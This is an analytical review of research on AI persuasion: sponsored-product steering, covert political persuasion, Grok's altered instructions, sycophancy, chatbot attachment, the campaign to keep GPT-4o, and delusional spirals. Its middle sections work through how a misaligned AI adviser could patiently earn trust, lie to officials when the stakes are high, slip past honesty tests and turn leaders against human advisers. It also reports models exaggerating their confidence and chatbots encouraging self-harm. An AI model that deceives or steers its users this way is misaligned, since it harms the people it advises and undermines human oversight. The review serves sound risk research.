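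In the analyst experiment, neither option was worse for the analyst. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied an assistant that served a sponsor instead of its user. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each chose a Kindle book to receive. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored in their own records, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They compared five ways of promoting these books.

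| Condition | What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
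| Explicit persuasion | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | A persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide what it was doing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Showing sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said. The labels reduced the effect by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. This is a bad sign for rules that rely on disclosure. The study's five models, each from a different developer, had similar effects.

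Secrecy made the chatbot less persuasive. People chose sponsored books about 41 percentage points more often than chance under ordinary persuasion, but only about 21 points more often under subtle persuasion. An AI trying to avoid suspicion might therefore have to give up about half of its influence. It would still risk detection, since 14.6% of users of the subtle chatbot reported noticing a bias.

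Most participants also had little reason to care which book they got. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, more than 60% in every condition took the money. Steering someone's choice between novels they value at less than a dollar is much easier than steering their choice between jobs or medical treatments.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used more serious decisions, but only hypothetical ones. The study gave 233 people scenarios about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each person talked with a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden aim, or an agent with a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

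In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim agent and 41.5% when it also had the tactics, compared with 12.8% with the neutral agent. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with the two manipulative agents. The figure for the neutral agent in those scenarios is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results.

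The tactics thus added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden aim, and may even have made the agent easier to detect. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the agent had the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it didn't. This comparison is rough because each group had only about 40 people. More than three-quarters of participants still called the manipulative agents helpful.

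### Writing assistants

An assistant that drafts text can influence what its users say as well as what they choose. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text either for or against social media. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side.

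People may have come to believe what they had written, or the suggestions may simply have given them arguments to read. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later compared these explanations with 2,582 participants writing about other social issues. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote changed their attitudes more than the same kind of material shown as ordinary text, so reading the arguments can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers measured attitudes soon after people wrote, when any effect would be strongest.

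### Eight weeks of political steering

Political views were much harder to change in everyday use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

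Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same question.

The 1-point effect probably can't be distinguished from zero. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. When opinion on a question is evenly split, a comparison between two groups of that size has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. On the attitude scale, the margin is about 0.09 standard deviations, more than twice the estimated effect. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow these margins, but they would have to shrink a great deal for an effect this small to be detectable.

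Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. Kalla's study supports Tadepalli's doubts about persuasion outside the laboratory more strongly than the election results Tadepalli relied on, because it randomly assigned people to groups and followed them through ordinary use.

### Why choices moved more than political views

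People's prior views probably explain part of the difference. Kalla's chatbot argued against an opinion each person already held, while a shopper looking at unfamiliar novels has no opinion of them to change. Even the analysts who took a side and then switched had formed their preference for one statistical measure only minutes earlier, and a preference like that is much easier to abandon than a political opinion.

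The stealth chatbot could also try to persuade people only when its subject came up. If its arguments had worked as well as the open conversation but had reached only one participant in 21, the average effect would have been 1 point. Researchers in the other experiments made the subject the task, so it always came up. An assistant would have many more chances to steer users if its hidden aim concerned something they ask about every day, such as which software to install.

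Delegation matters too, because someone who asks for a recommendation wants an answer and often acts on it at once. Even if the influence fades later, the book has already been ordered or the estimate is already in the report. People don't have to act on an opinion about economic policy that day, so they have time to hear the other side.

These explanations fit the results, but nobody has tested them against one another. An experiment could do so by having an assistant steer people on a practical choice they already have firm views about. The writing studies changed attitudes on social issues, which suggests that delegation isn't the only thing that matters.

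A misaligned AI would often gain more from steering people's choices than from changing their opinions. It might gain little from changing a technician's views on economic policy, but a great deal from influencing which monitoring tool he installs. The same applies to officials who rely on AI advice.

### Small effects on many users

Even a small effect can change many people's answers if an assistant has enough users. Among 10 million users, covert steering with a 1-point effect would change the answers of 100,000 people. If the assistant instead openly offered to argue its case and 2% of users accepted, a 21-point effect on those 200,000 people would change the answers of 42,000. On these figures, open persuasion would change more answers than covert steering only if more than about 5% of users accepted.

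The 2% response rate is an assumption, slightly above the rate of just over 1% for the campaign texts that CBS News described. At that lower rate, open persuasion would change about 25,000 answers, though an assistant that people already use might get a better response. The open conversation also came at the end of Kalla's experiment, so its effect probably had little time to fade.

Uncertainty about the 1-point effect matters much more. With a margin of error of 4 points, the true effect could be zero or as high as 5 points, in which case stealth would change the answers of 500,000 people. The experiment therefore can't show which method would persuade more people.

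The numbers on steering choices are more reliable. If a tenth of the 10 million users asked for a recommendation and the assistant was as effective as the subtle bookseller, it would redirect about 207,000 choices. That could send a lot of business to a company the AI was trying to help, though the effect would probably be smaller for expensive purchases.

### The changes to Grok in 2025

Scale also makes steering easier to discover, because more people can notice the same oddity. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X, including some about baseball. Users noticed within hours. The next day xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish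 the instructions and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Users caught this change quickly because it was crude and the replies were public. An earlier change was closer to covert steering. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An answer with a few sources missing looks normal, but Grok displayed the instruction when users asked about it. An xAI executive blamed an employee for the change, and the company removed the instruction.

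In both cases a person had written the instruction in plain English, where others could find it. A misaligned AI's aim would come from its training and would lie in billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like a sentence. The two discoveries are therefore weak evidence that people would catch such an AI quickly, and attempts that nobody noticed would not appear in the record. Investigators could still test its behaviour by giving the assistant in the manager's office the same comparison many times, swapping the names of the two products, and checking whether it held its rival to a stricter standard.

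## AI advisers to leaders and officials

An AI gains more power by steering a user's choices when the user is a minister or a general. Elite capture means gaining control over decisions through the few people who make them. It avoids most of the obstacles to mass persuasion, such as having to get the attention of millions of people who have already made up their minds. Suppose a committee of nine decides by majority how strictly to inspect AI data centres, and four members already favour the policy that serves the AI's goals. The AI then has to change only one member's vote. That member may already consult the AI every day, and may have no settled view on such a technical question.

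Officials are in some ways harder to influence than voters. They are used to being lobbied, they have staff who can check claims, and their rivals would gain by exposing a mistake. Even a leader who does what an AI wants can give it only what that leader controls. If a minister issues a bizarre order, civil servants may refuse to carry it out, courts may overturn it, and the minister's party may find a replacement.

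### The politician and the longtime adviser

A January 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, argues that these protections could fail. It considers AI systems that outperform people at every job a person can do remotely and make AI research 100 times faster. It also assumes that these systems are trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods, either because they seek power or because someone, such as a foreign state, tampered with their training.

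The argument has three steps. Officials adopt AI because it is useful. They then come to trust it because its advice is good, and ignoring it starts to put them at a disadvantage. Meanwhile, the AI selects and summarises the information they would need to detect its lies.

In the essay's main example, a politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state later spends $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI helps her recover, and she learns to listen to it. Later it tells her that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that he is often absent. A think tank report, fabricated by an AI, describes his foreign policy advice as consistently wrong. Emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence in his favour, it gives her the weakest arguments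 available. She now has half a dozen sources against him, all traceable to the same AI.

An AI adviser can deceive an official without brilliant rhetoric. If it has already told her many surprising things that were true, she has no particular reason to check the one that is a lie.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that corrections would fail. The essay compares the politician to tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe, but those executives profited from saying so, whereas she loses a loyal ally if she is wrong. She can also ask the adviser to respond to the accusation, and her staff can call the think tank. An AI could make the deception much harder to expose by leaving out the forgeries and mentioning only the adviser's real mistakes, never his successes, but this would also weaken the case for dismissing him.

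### Persuasion or deference

One critic replied to the essay that human technical advisers are often misaligned too. The critic said that they exaggerate threats from their own field and have political biases, and that politicians trust them too much or too little, but that these problems have not destroyed any democracies. The critic expected AI advisers to cause similar problems, unless events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to them on almost everything, even with advisers arguing on both sides. The critic also doubted that developers would let their AIs speak without restrictions on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned.

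The essay answered that a human adviser can influence only a few decision makers, who still mostly judge for themselves whether the advice is true. An AI could advise many of them at once. It would also act as an executive assistant, summarising the documents and conversations a leader would use to judge its advice.

The critic accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to rely on an AI that capable, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word. A better word is deference, which means acting on an adviser's recommendation without checking the reasons because its record is good. The distinction matters because an experiment that measures how well a model argues would not detect the influence of an AI that argues no better than anyone else but has been right for two years. The analysts who adopted their agent's methods may have been deferring in this way.

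But renaming the problem does not answer the author's point about scale. Thousands of human advisers have different biases, some of which cancel out, whereas copies of one model are likely to share theirs. The author was less convincing when the critic asked what catastrophe an AI could cause that ordinary advisers would not. The author replied that many small decisions might add up to a catastrophe, or that a few, such as whom a leader dismisses, might matter a great deal. Both are possible but too vague to test.

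### Why a good record cannot prove honesty

Deferring to an adviser makes sense only if its record shows that it can be trusted on the next question. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Joel Sobel (1985) modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In the model, an adviser becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it can then benefit if it chooses to "cash in" on that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the idea to politics and pointed out that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to gain more opportunities later.

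Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10% chance that her AI adviser is dishonest. It then answers 50 minor questions correctly. An honest adviser of its ability would have got all 50 right. So would a patient dishonest one, which tells the truth while the stakes are low. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the adviser is dishonest is now

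(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%.

She has learned nothing about the adviser's honesty from the 50 answers, and 5,000 more would not help. The answers would be evidence against an adviser that lied without waiting for the right moment. If it lied on one question in 20, it would have only about an 8% chance of getting through 50 questions without a wrong answer (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). If that were the only kind of dishonest adviser, her estimate of the chance that it is dishonest would fall below 1%.

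The minister has also learned that the adviser is competent. That gives her a better reason to follow its advice if it is honest, but competence also makes a dishonest adviser more dangerous.

In a simple model, a dishonest adviser lies when the gain from the lie exceeds the chance of discovery multiplied by the value of remaining trusted. If remaining trusted is worth 40 units to it and the chance of discovery is 25%, it will lie only for a gain of more than 10 units. It will lie for less if discovery is less likely. For example, a minister who dismisses a loyal aide because the adviser falsely called him disloyal may never find out the truth. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon also places less value on remaining trusted, and one that could gain lasting control through a single lie would no longer need anyone's trust afterwards.

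Research on how people take advice is only partly reassuring. According to *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), advisers gain reputation slowly and lose it after a couple of bad suggestions, so getting caught would do a deceptive AI serious damage. But an algorithm's reputation affects people's trust more when the stakes are high, which is when a deceptive AI that had waited for its chance would use it. People also struggle to ignore a discredited source completely. In studies where people estimated a quantity, even persistently bad advice shifted their final estimates by about 10%, compared with almost 50% for advice they considered perfect.

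A cautious minister might start the AI on unimportant questions and increase the stakes gradually. This would expose incompetence and impatience, but a patient adviser would wait until the stakes were high. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, studied a related game in which the person receiving advice, not the adviser, may have a hidden bias. When the possible conflict of interest was large, starting with small stakes was best for both sides. But a biased recipient sometimes acted as if unbiased early on to get good information later. The result doesn't directly apply to a dishonest adviser, though such an adviser would have a similar incentive to hide its aims.

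A test can distinguish an honest adviser from a patient dishonest one only if it asks a question that they would answer differently. The dishonest adviser must expect to gain by lying and believe that the decision is real, and the examiners must already know the truth. For example, once independent experts have established whether a particular inspection of AI systems found serious faults, officials could ask the AI the same question and let it believe that the inspectors' funding depends on its answer.

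If a dishonest adviser would lie in 80% of such tests, a single honest answer would reduce the minister's suspicion from 10% to about 2%. If it recognised half of the tests and answered honestly in those, her suspicion would fall only to about 6%. If it recognised all of them, her suspicion would stay at 10%.

### What language models do when their interests conflict

These calculations assume an adviser that plans ahead for its own benefit. Two studies from 2026 gave language models a reason to mislead the people they advised, and the models behaved quite differently.

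*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. The AI reports high or low confidence, and the user then decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. The paper proves that always reporting honestly is not an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour). If the user believed every report, she would put a failure down to bad luck, so the AI could safely exaggerate.

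The researchers then put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour would lose the user 68% of the possible gain from delegating. Most of that loss (71%) came from information missing from the model's reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the model exaggerated could not recover it.

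*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had more reassuring results. Its models saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to guess it. Their instructions rewarded a guess that was slightly too high. The models usually stated the true number plus the amount by which they wanted the receiver to overshoot, so anyone who knew that amount could subtract it. In theory, a self-interested sender should instead be vague, and under the largest conflict of interest it should say only whether the number is in a lower or an upper range.

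On a scale from 0 (the messages carry no information) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the size of the conflict. The theory predicted 0.18 to 0.53. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The newer reasoning models could often produce the vague messages when the researchers told them how many ranges to use, so they seem to have had the skill but not to have used it unprompted.

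The form of the message probably explains part of the difference. A receiver can correct a number that is always 0.12 too high, but cannot tell a true "high confidence" from a false one. An official's situation is often closer to the second case, because advice to approve or reject a plan contains no number to adjust. Each message in the number game was also a separate exchange, so the models could not build or exploit a reputation. Neither study tested whether a model would tell the truth for months in order to deceive someone later.

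### How far governments rely on AI

Governments have adopted AI quickly, which supports the essay's first step. According to the essay, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and promised leading models on all of the department's classified and unclassified networks "very soon". He also planned to give AI "all appropriate data" from military computer systems. Eight months earlier, someone had changed Grok's instructions without xAI's authorisation. But staff access to a model doesn't show that commanders follow its advice. They may use it mainly to summarise documents.

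UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, citing The Guardian, reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, has said he regularly asks AI tools for "another opinion". After critics objected, his spokesperson said that he did not use sensitive information. That addresses the risk of leaks but not the risk that the tools influence him. He presumably has an opinion of his own to compare with theirs, though, so his remark is evidence that he uses AI tools but not that he defers to them.

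Albania went further, at least in appearance, in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI "minister" called Diella. It addressed parliament on a screen as a woman in traditional dress. The government said Diella would help tackle corruption in public spending (Fortune, 2025), and Rama promised that public procurement would be "100 percent free of corruption", according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. In its speech, Diella claimed to have "no personal ambition or interests" (Global Finance, *Albania*), but a dishonest adviser would claim the same.

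It is unclear how much Diella decides. DW notes that other people may write its script, in which case they hold the power. Less conspicuous uses of AI could matter more. Albania has used AI to translate its laws and align them with European Union law, according to *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026). It also plans to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. The assistants will brief members on sessions they missed and suggest responses during debates. If one model wrote all those briefings, a slant in it would reach all 83 members, and those who missed the session would be unlikely to notice.

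A British case comes closer to deference. According to a reader's comment on the essay, police banned Israeli fans from a football match and cited evidence that an AI had made up, including a visit by the Israeli team to Britain that never took place. The local police chief resigned over it. The police had relied on a claim that was easy to check, which is also why people found the error. However, the error was accidental.

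Announcements about new AI tools contain none of the information needed to properly measure how much officials defer to them. Researchers would have to record what officials intended to do before they saw the AI's advice, what they did afterwards, and how often they checked its reasons.

### Competing advisers

A leader could consult several AIs and hope that one would expose another's lies. According to the essay, this works only if the second AI is willing and able to expose the first. Even then, the leader might attribute their disagreement to an ordinary error, or start trusting one of them more. Another concern in the essay is that leaders who distrust their AIs will be slower than rivals who don't, and will lose out to them.

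The value of a second or third opinion depends on whether the advisers fail independently. Suppose each of three AIs has a 10% chance of giving the same misleading answer. If their failures are independent, all three will mislead the leader 0.1% of the time (0.1³). If half of each AI's failures come from a flaw that all three share, all three will mislead the leader about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often. If they share every flaw, the figure is 10%, and consulting three AIs is no safer than consulting one.

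Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so they probably share some flaws. They may also rely on the same sources. In the essay's example, a rival AI that read the fabricated think tank report might honestly agree that the adviser had performed badly.

Shared aims are a more serious problem because the AIs could support one another without communicating. If two models built in rival countries disagreed about tariffs, each would have a reason to point out what the other had left out. But if both aimed for fewer restrictions on AI, they might give the same slanted advice about inspections. A leader who had seen them disagree on other issues could mistake this agreement for strong evidence.

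Competition doesn't always give an adviser more reason to earn trust. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI. The adviser can pay to seem more credible, for example by getting a certificate or an endorsement. In the model, as more clients use personal AI, this investment becomes more worthwhile if extra trust in the adviser improves decisions mainly when clients consult the AI, and less worthwhile if it does so mainly when they don't. A dishonest adviser could also seem credible by buying the same certificate.

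Human advisers with their own contacts are less likely to share an AI's flaws, even if they know less. They can phone the people whose views the AI has summarised and find out whether it left anything out. A misaligned AI therefore has a reason to turn a leader against such advisers early, before it tells any lie they could expose.

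## Devoted users and delusional spirals

An AI adviser can win trust by being right, but chatbots have also won some users' devotion by being warm and agreeable. A few users have come to hold dangerous false beliefs. News reports often group these cases under the name "AI psychosis", but they involve four different things, and a person can have one without the others.

| Term | Meaning | What a misaligned AI might gain from it |
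|---|---|---|
| Attachment | An emotional bond with the chatbot | Goodwill, time and personal information |
| Dependence | Difficulty managing without the chatbot | A user who would find it hard to stop |
| Advocacy | Speaking or campaigning on the chatbot's behalf | Public pressure against switching it off |
| Delusion | A fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change | A user who may act on the belief, though unpredictably |

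People can depend on a chatbot without feeling any affection for it, as a novelist might when she uses one for her drafts, and they can love a chatbot while fully understanding that it is software.

### How training for approval produces flattery

Sycophancy probably contributes to all four. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study with academic co-authors, describes the kind of training that encourages it. Developers train a model on a huge amount of text. They then collect people's judgements of its answers and use them to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will like. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the preference model. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreeing raises the score.

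Users' ratings of Claude suggest that this incentive is real. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message that ended a relationship, a user who has accepted a false belief doesn't know there is anything to regret.

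However, Anthropic's preference model did little to reward or discourage such answers in a test on 360 invented conversations. Training for approval can therefore produce sycophancy, but the amount depends on how developers collect and use people's judgements.

Long conversations can make delusional spirals worse. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement with the user. A user whose hunch has just been praised may also return with a bolder one. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the conversations they judged to have a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs escalated as they went on. A chatbot with a memory could carry old praise and claims into new conversations, though the best experiment on memory found that it made surprisingly little difference.

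### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

That experiment came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and the University of Oxford. It tested "relationship-seeking", which *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) defines as producing output that encourages users to treat an AI as a social partner.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of Llama, a freely available model from Meta. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards or away from a trait. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version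 to talk to for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly chose who discussed personal matters and who discussed politics, and whose chatbot could draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

People became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking version, which was at 0.5 on a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the warmest version). The warmest version put some people off. The researchers placed the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.28, so making ordinary chatbots somewhat warmer could increase attachment.

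People's enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0–100 scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Meanwhile, people reported increasing sadness when conversations ended, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the relationship-seeking versions also ended the month 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship than users of the colder ones.

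Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to like the chatbot less but feel sadder about parting from it. A quarter of people would fit this pattern if liking and sadness each rose or fell at random, so the comparison between groups is better evidence than the 23% figure. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one extra person fitted the pattern. When the conversations were also personal instead of political, one extra person in every 11 did.

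At the end of the month, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had only one conversation with it, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Some of the goodbyes were probably just polite, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

Access to earlier conversations made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious, but had no detectable effect on most other measures. Warmth may have substituted for memory, since people thought the relationship-seeking versions were more tailored to them even without this access. Memory might matter more over several years than over four weeks.

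The month of conversations did not detectably improve people's mental health or social lives. Over that month, the relationship-seeking versions raised belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points compared with the colder ones, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. The change is small, but it happened without anyone setting out to argue that AI is conscious, and the belief could make people reluctant to switch an AI off.

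### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested online within hours. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the complaints, and the company brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for things such as work, and 6% did both. One person who had named their chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the old model again.

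Losing the choice seems to have angered people separately from losing the model. Posts that mentioned the loss of choice used the language of rights 28% of the time, compared with 15% for other posts. Among the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced", 52% used it. Posts that mentioned the loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. A company might therefore face milder protests if it gave people notice and let them keep an old model for a while, but it could not safely do this with a dangerous model.

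The campaign saved the model only temporarily. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that developers would lose access to GPT-4o that February. Supporters of the old model called its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

There is no public evidence that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders. Its users organised themselves, which suggests that a misaligned AI could gain supporters just by being pleasant company. Investigators who searched such an AI's conversations for a recruitment campaign would find nothing. GPT-4o's users also did not transfer their loyalty to its replacement, and loyalty of this kind would help an AI that wanted to avoid being replaced.

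However, the 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts, some of them possibly automated, so they are weak evidence of how many ChatGPT users felt this way. Lai also found that posters rarely talked of moving their companion to another service, because they saw it as inseparable from OpenAI's. Their only option was to appeal to the company, which could still switch the model off.

### How a delusional spiral develops

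A delusional spiral is a series of conversations in which a chatbot and its user strengthen a false belief together. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) retell the case of an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived.

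*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a similar course in many reported cases. With details from other studies, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The user moves from practical questions to personal or philosophical ones.
2. The user mentions a tentative idea, and the chatbot repeats it approvingly and makes it sound more important.
3. The user returns with a more confident version, and the chatbot agrees with that too.
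4. The chatbot explains away objections, while the user may spend less time with people who would raise them.
5. The user acts on the belief, for example by confronting a supposed enemy or announcing a discovery.

The change usually takes days or weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that there is rarely a single tipping point, so a safety check of individual messages could easily miss the change.

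The most detailed evidence comes from 19 people who shared their chat logs, or whose families did, because they believed a chatbot had caused psychological harm. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to label all 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within its next few messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

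Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

The chatbots often responded poorly to people in crisis. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in either 17% or 33% of cases; the paper gives both figures. The percentages for suicidal and violent thoughts are based on 69 and 82 messages respectively, so a few conversations could change them a lot.

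These logs show how delusional spirals unfold in conversation, but they have no comparison group, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion. If chatbots flatter everyone this much, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm and others did not.

### How flattery can mislead a careful thinker

To test whether only careless people fall into a spiral, Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule.

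She starts out undecided about a claim, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds she voices an opinion, usually the one she currently finds more likely. The chatbot then considers two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise pointing towards the falsehood, and reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, without trying to convince her of anything in particular.

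If a simulated user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each report in favour of a belief multiplies its odds by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). To go from undecided to 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs to hear 12 more reports for it than against it, because 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1 (1.5¹¹ ≈ 86 and 1.5¹² ≈ 130). A chatbot that always flattered and could invent evidence confirmed whichever opinion users voiced first, and half of them became 99% sure of the falsehood.

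Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem. In 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), at least one of the two true facts supports the falsehood, so a flattering chatbot can mention it. An impartial chatbot would mention such a fact in only 40% of rounds. Once the user leans towards the falsehood, she voices it more often and then hears more facts in its favour.

Warning the user also helped. The researchers simulated a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, though at moderate rates of sycophancy they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. When flattery was very frequent, the user noticed and discounted it. A chatbot that could say only true things misled warned users more than one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

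These results come from a simulation, and few real people are as isolated as the simulated user, who never reads a newspaper or asks a friend. She also starts with no opinion, and spirals were less common when she was given a stronger initial belief in the truth. The simulation shows how flattery could mislead someone who reasons well, but not how often it does. It also suggests that an outside source of evidence may protect people better than a warning, because what they hear would no longer depend only on what they say.

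### How common these cases are

Researchers have counted different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. The clinical estimate comes from a search of records at an American medical centre, reported in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). The paper also quotes a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025.

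| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose records described chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% (28 of 215,712) |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |

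Bergson and colleagues overstate the agreement when they say that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure is about five times as high, even though it covers only one week, and it includes people whose illness may have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The clinical figure covers more than three years and is probably too low, because doctors and patients don't always bring up chatbots.

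Anthropic used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Its figures count conversations, not people, and one person can have hundreds. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it when the conversation ended, and some had already broken off relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it.

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.07% of 800 million is 560,000. That is a rough estimate of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The number whom ChatGPT made ill could be far smaller.

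### Cause, trigger or coincidence

A chatbot could make a healthy person ill, set off an illness in someone already at risk, worsen an existing illness, or just happen to be used by someone who is ill. Bergson and colleagues tried to separate some of these possibilities. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 cases and had become the subject of the delusion in 6. It seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases. They couldn't classify the remaining case.

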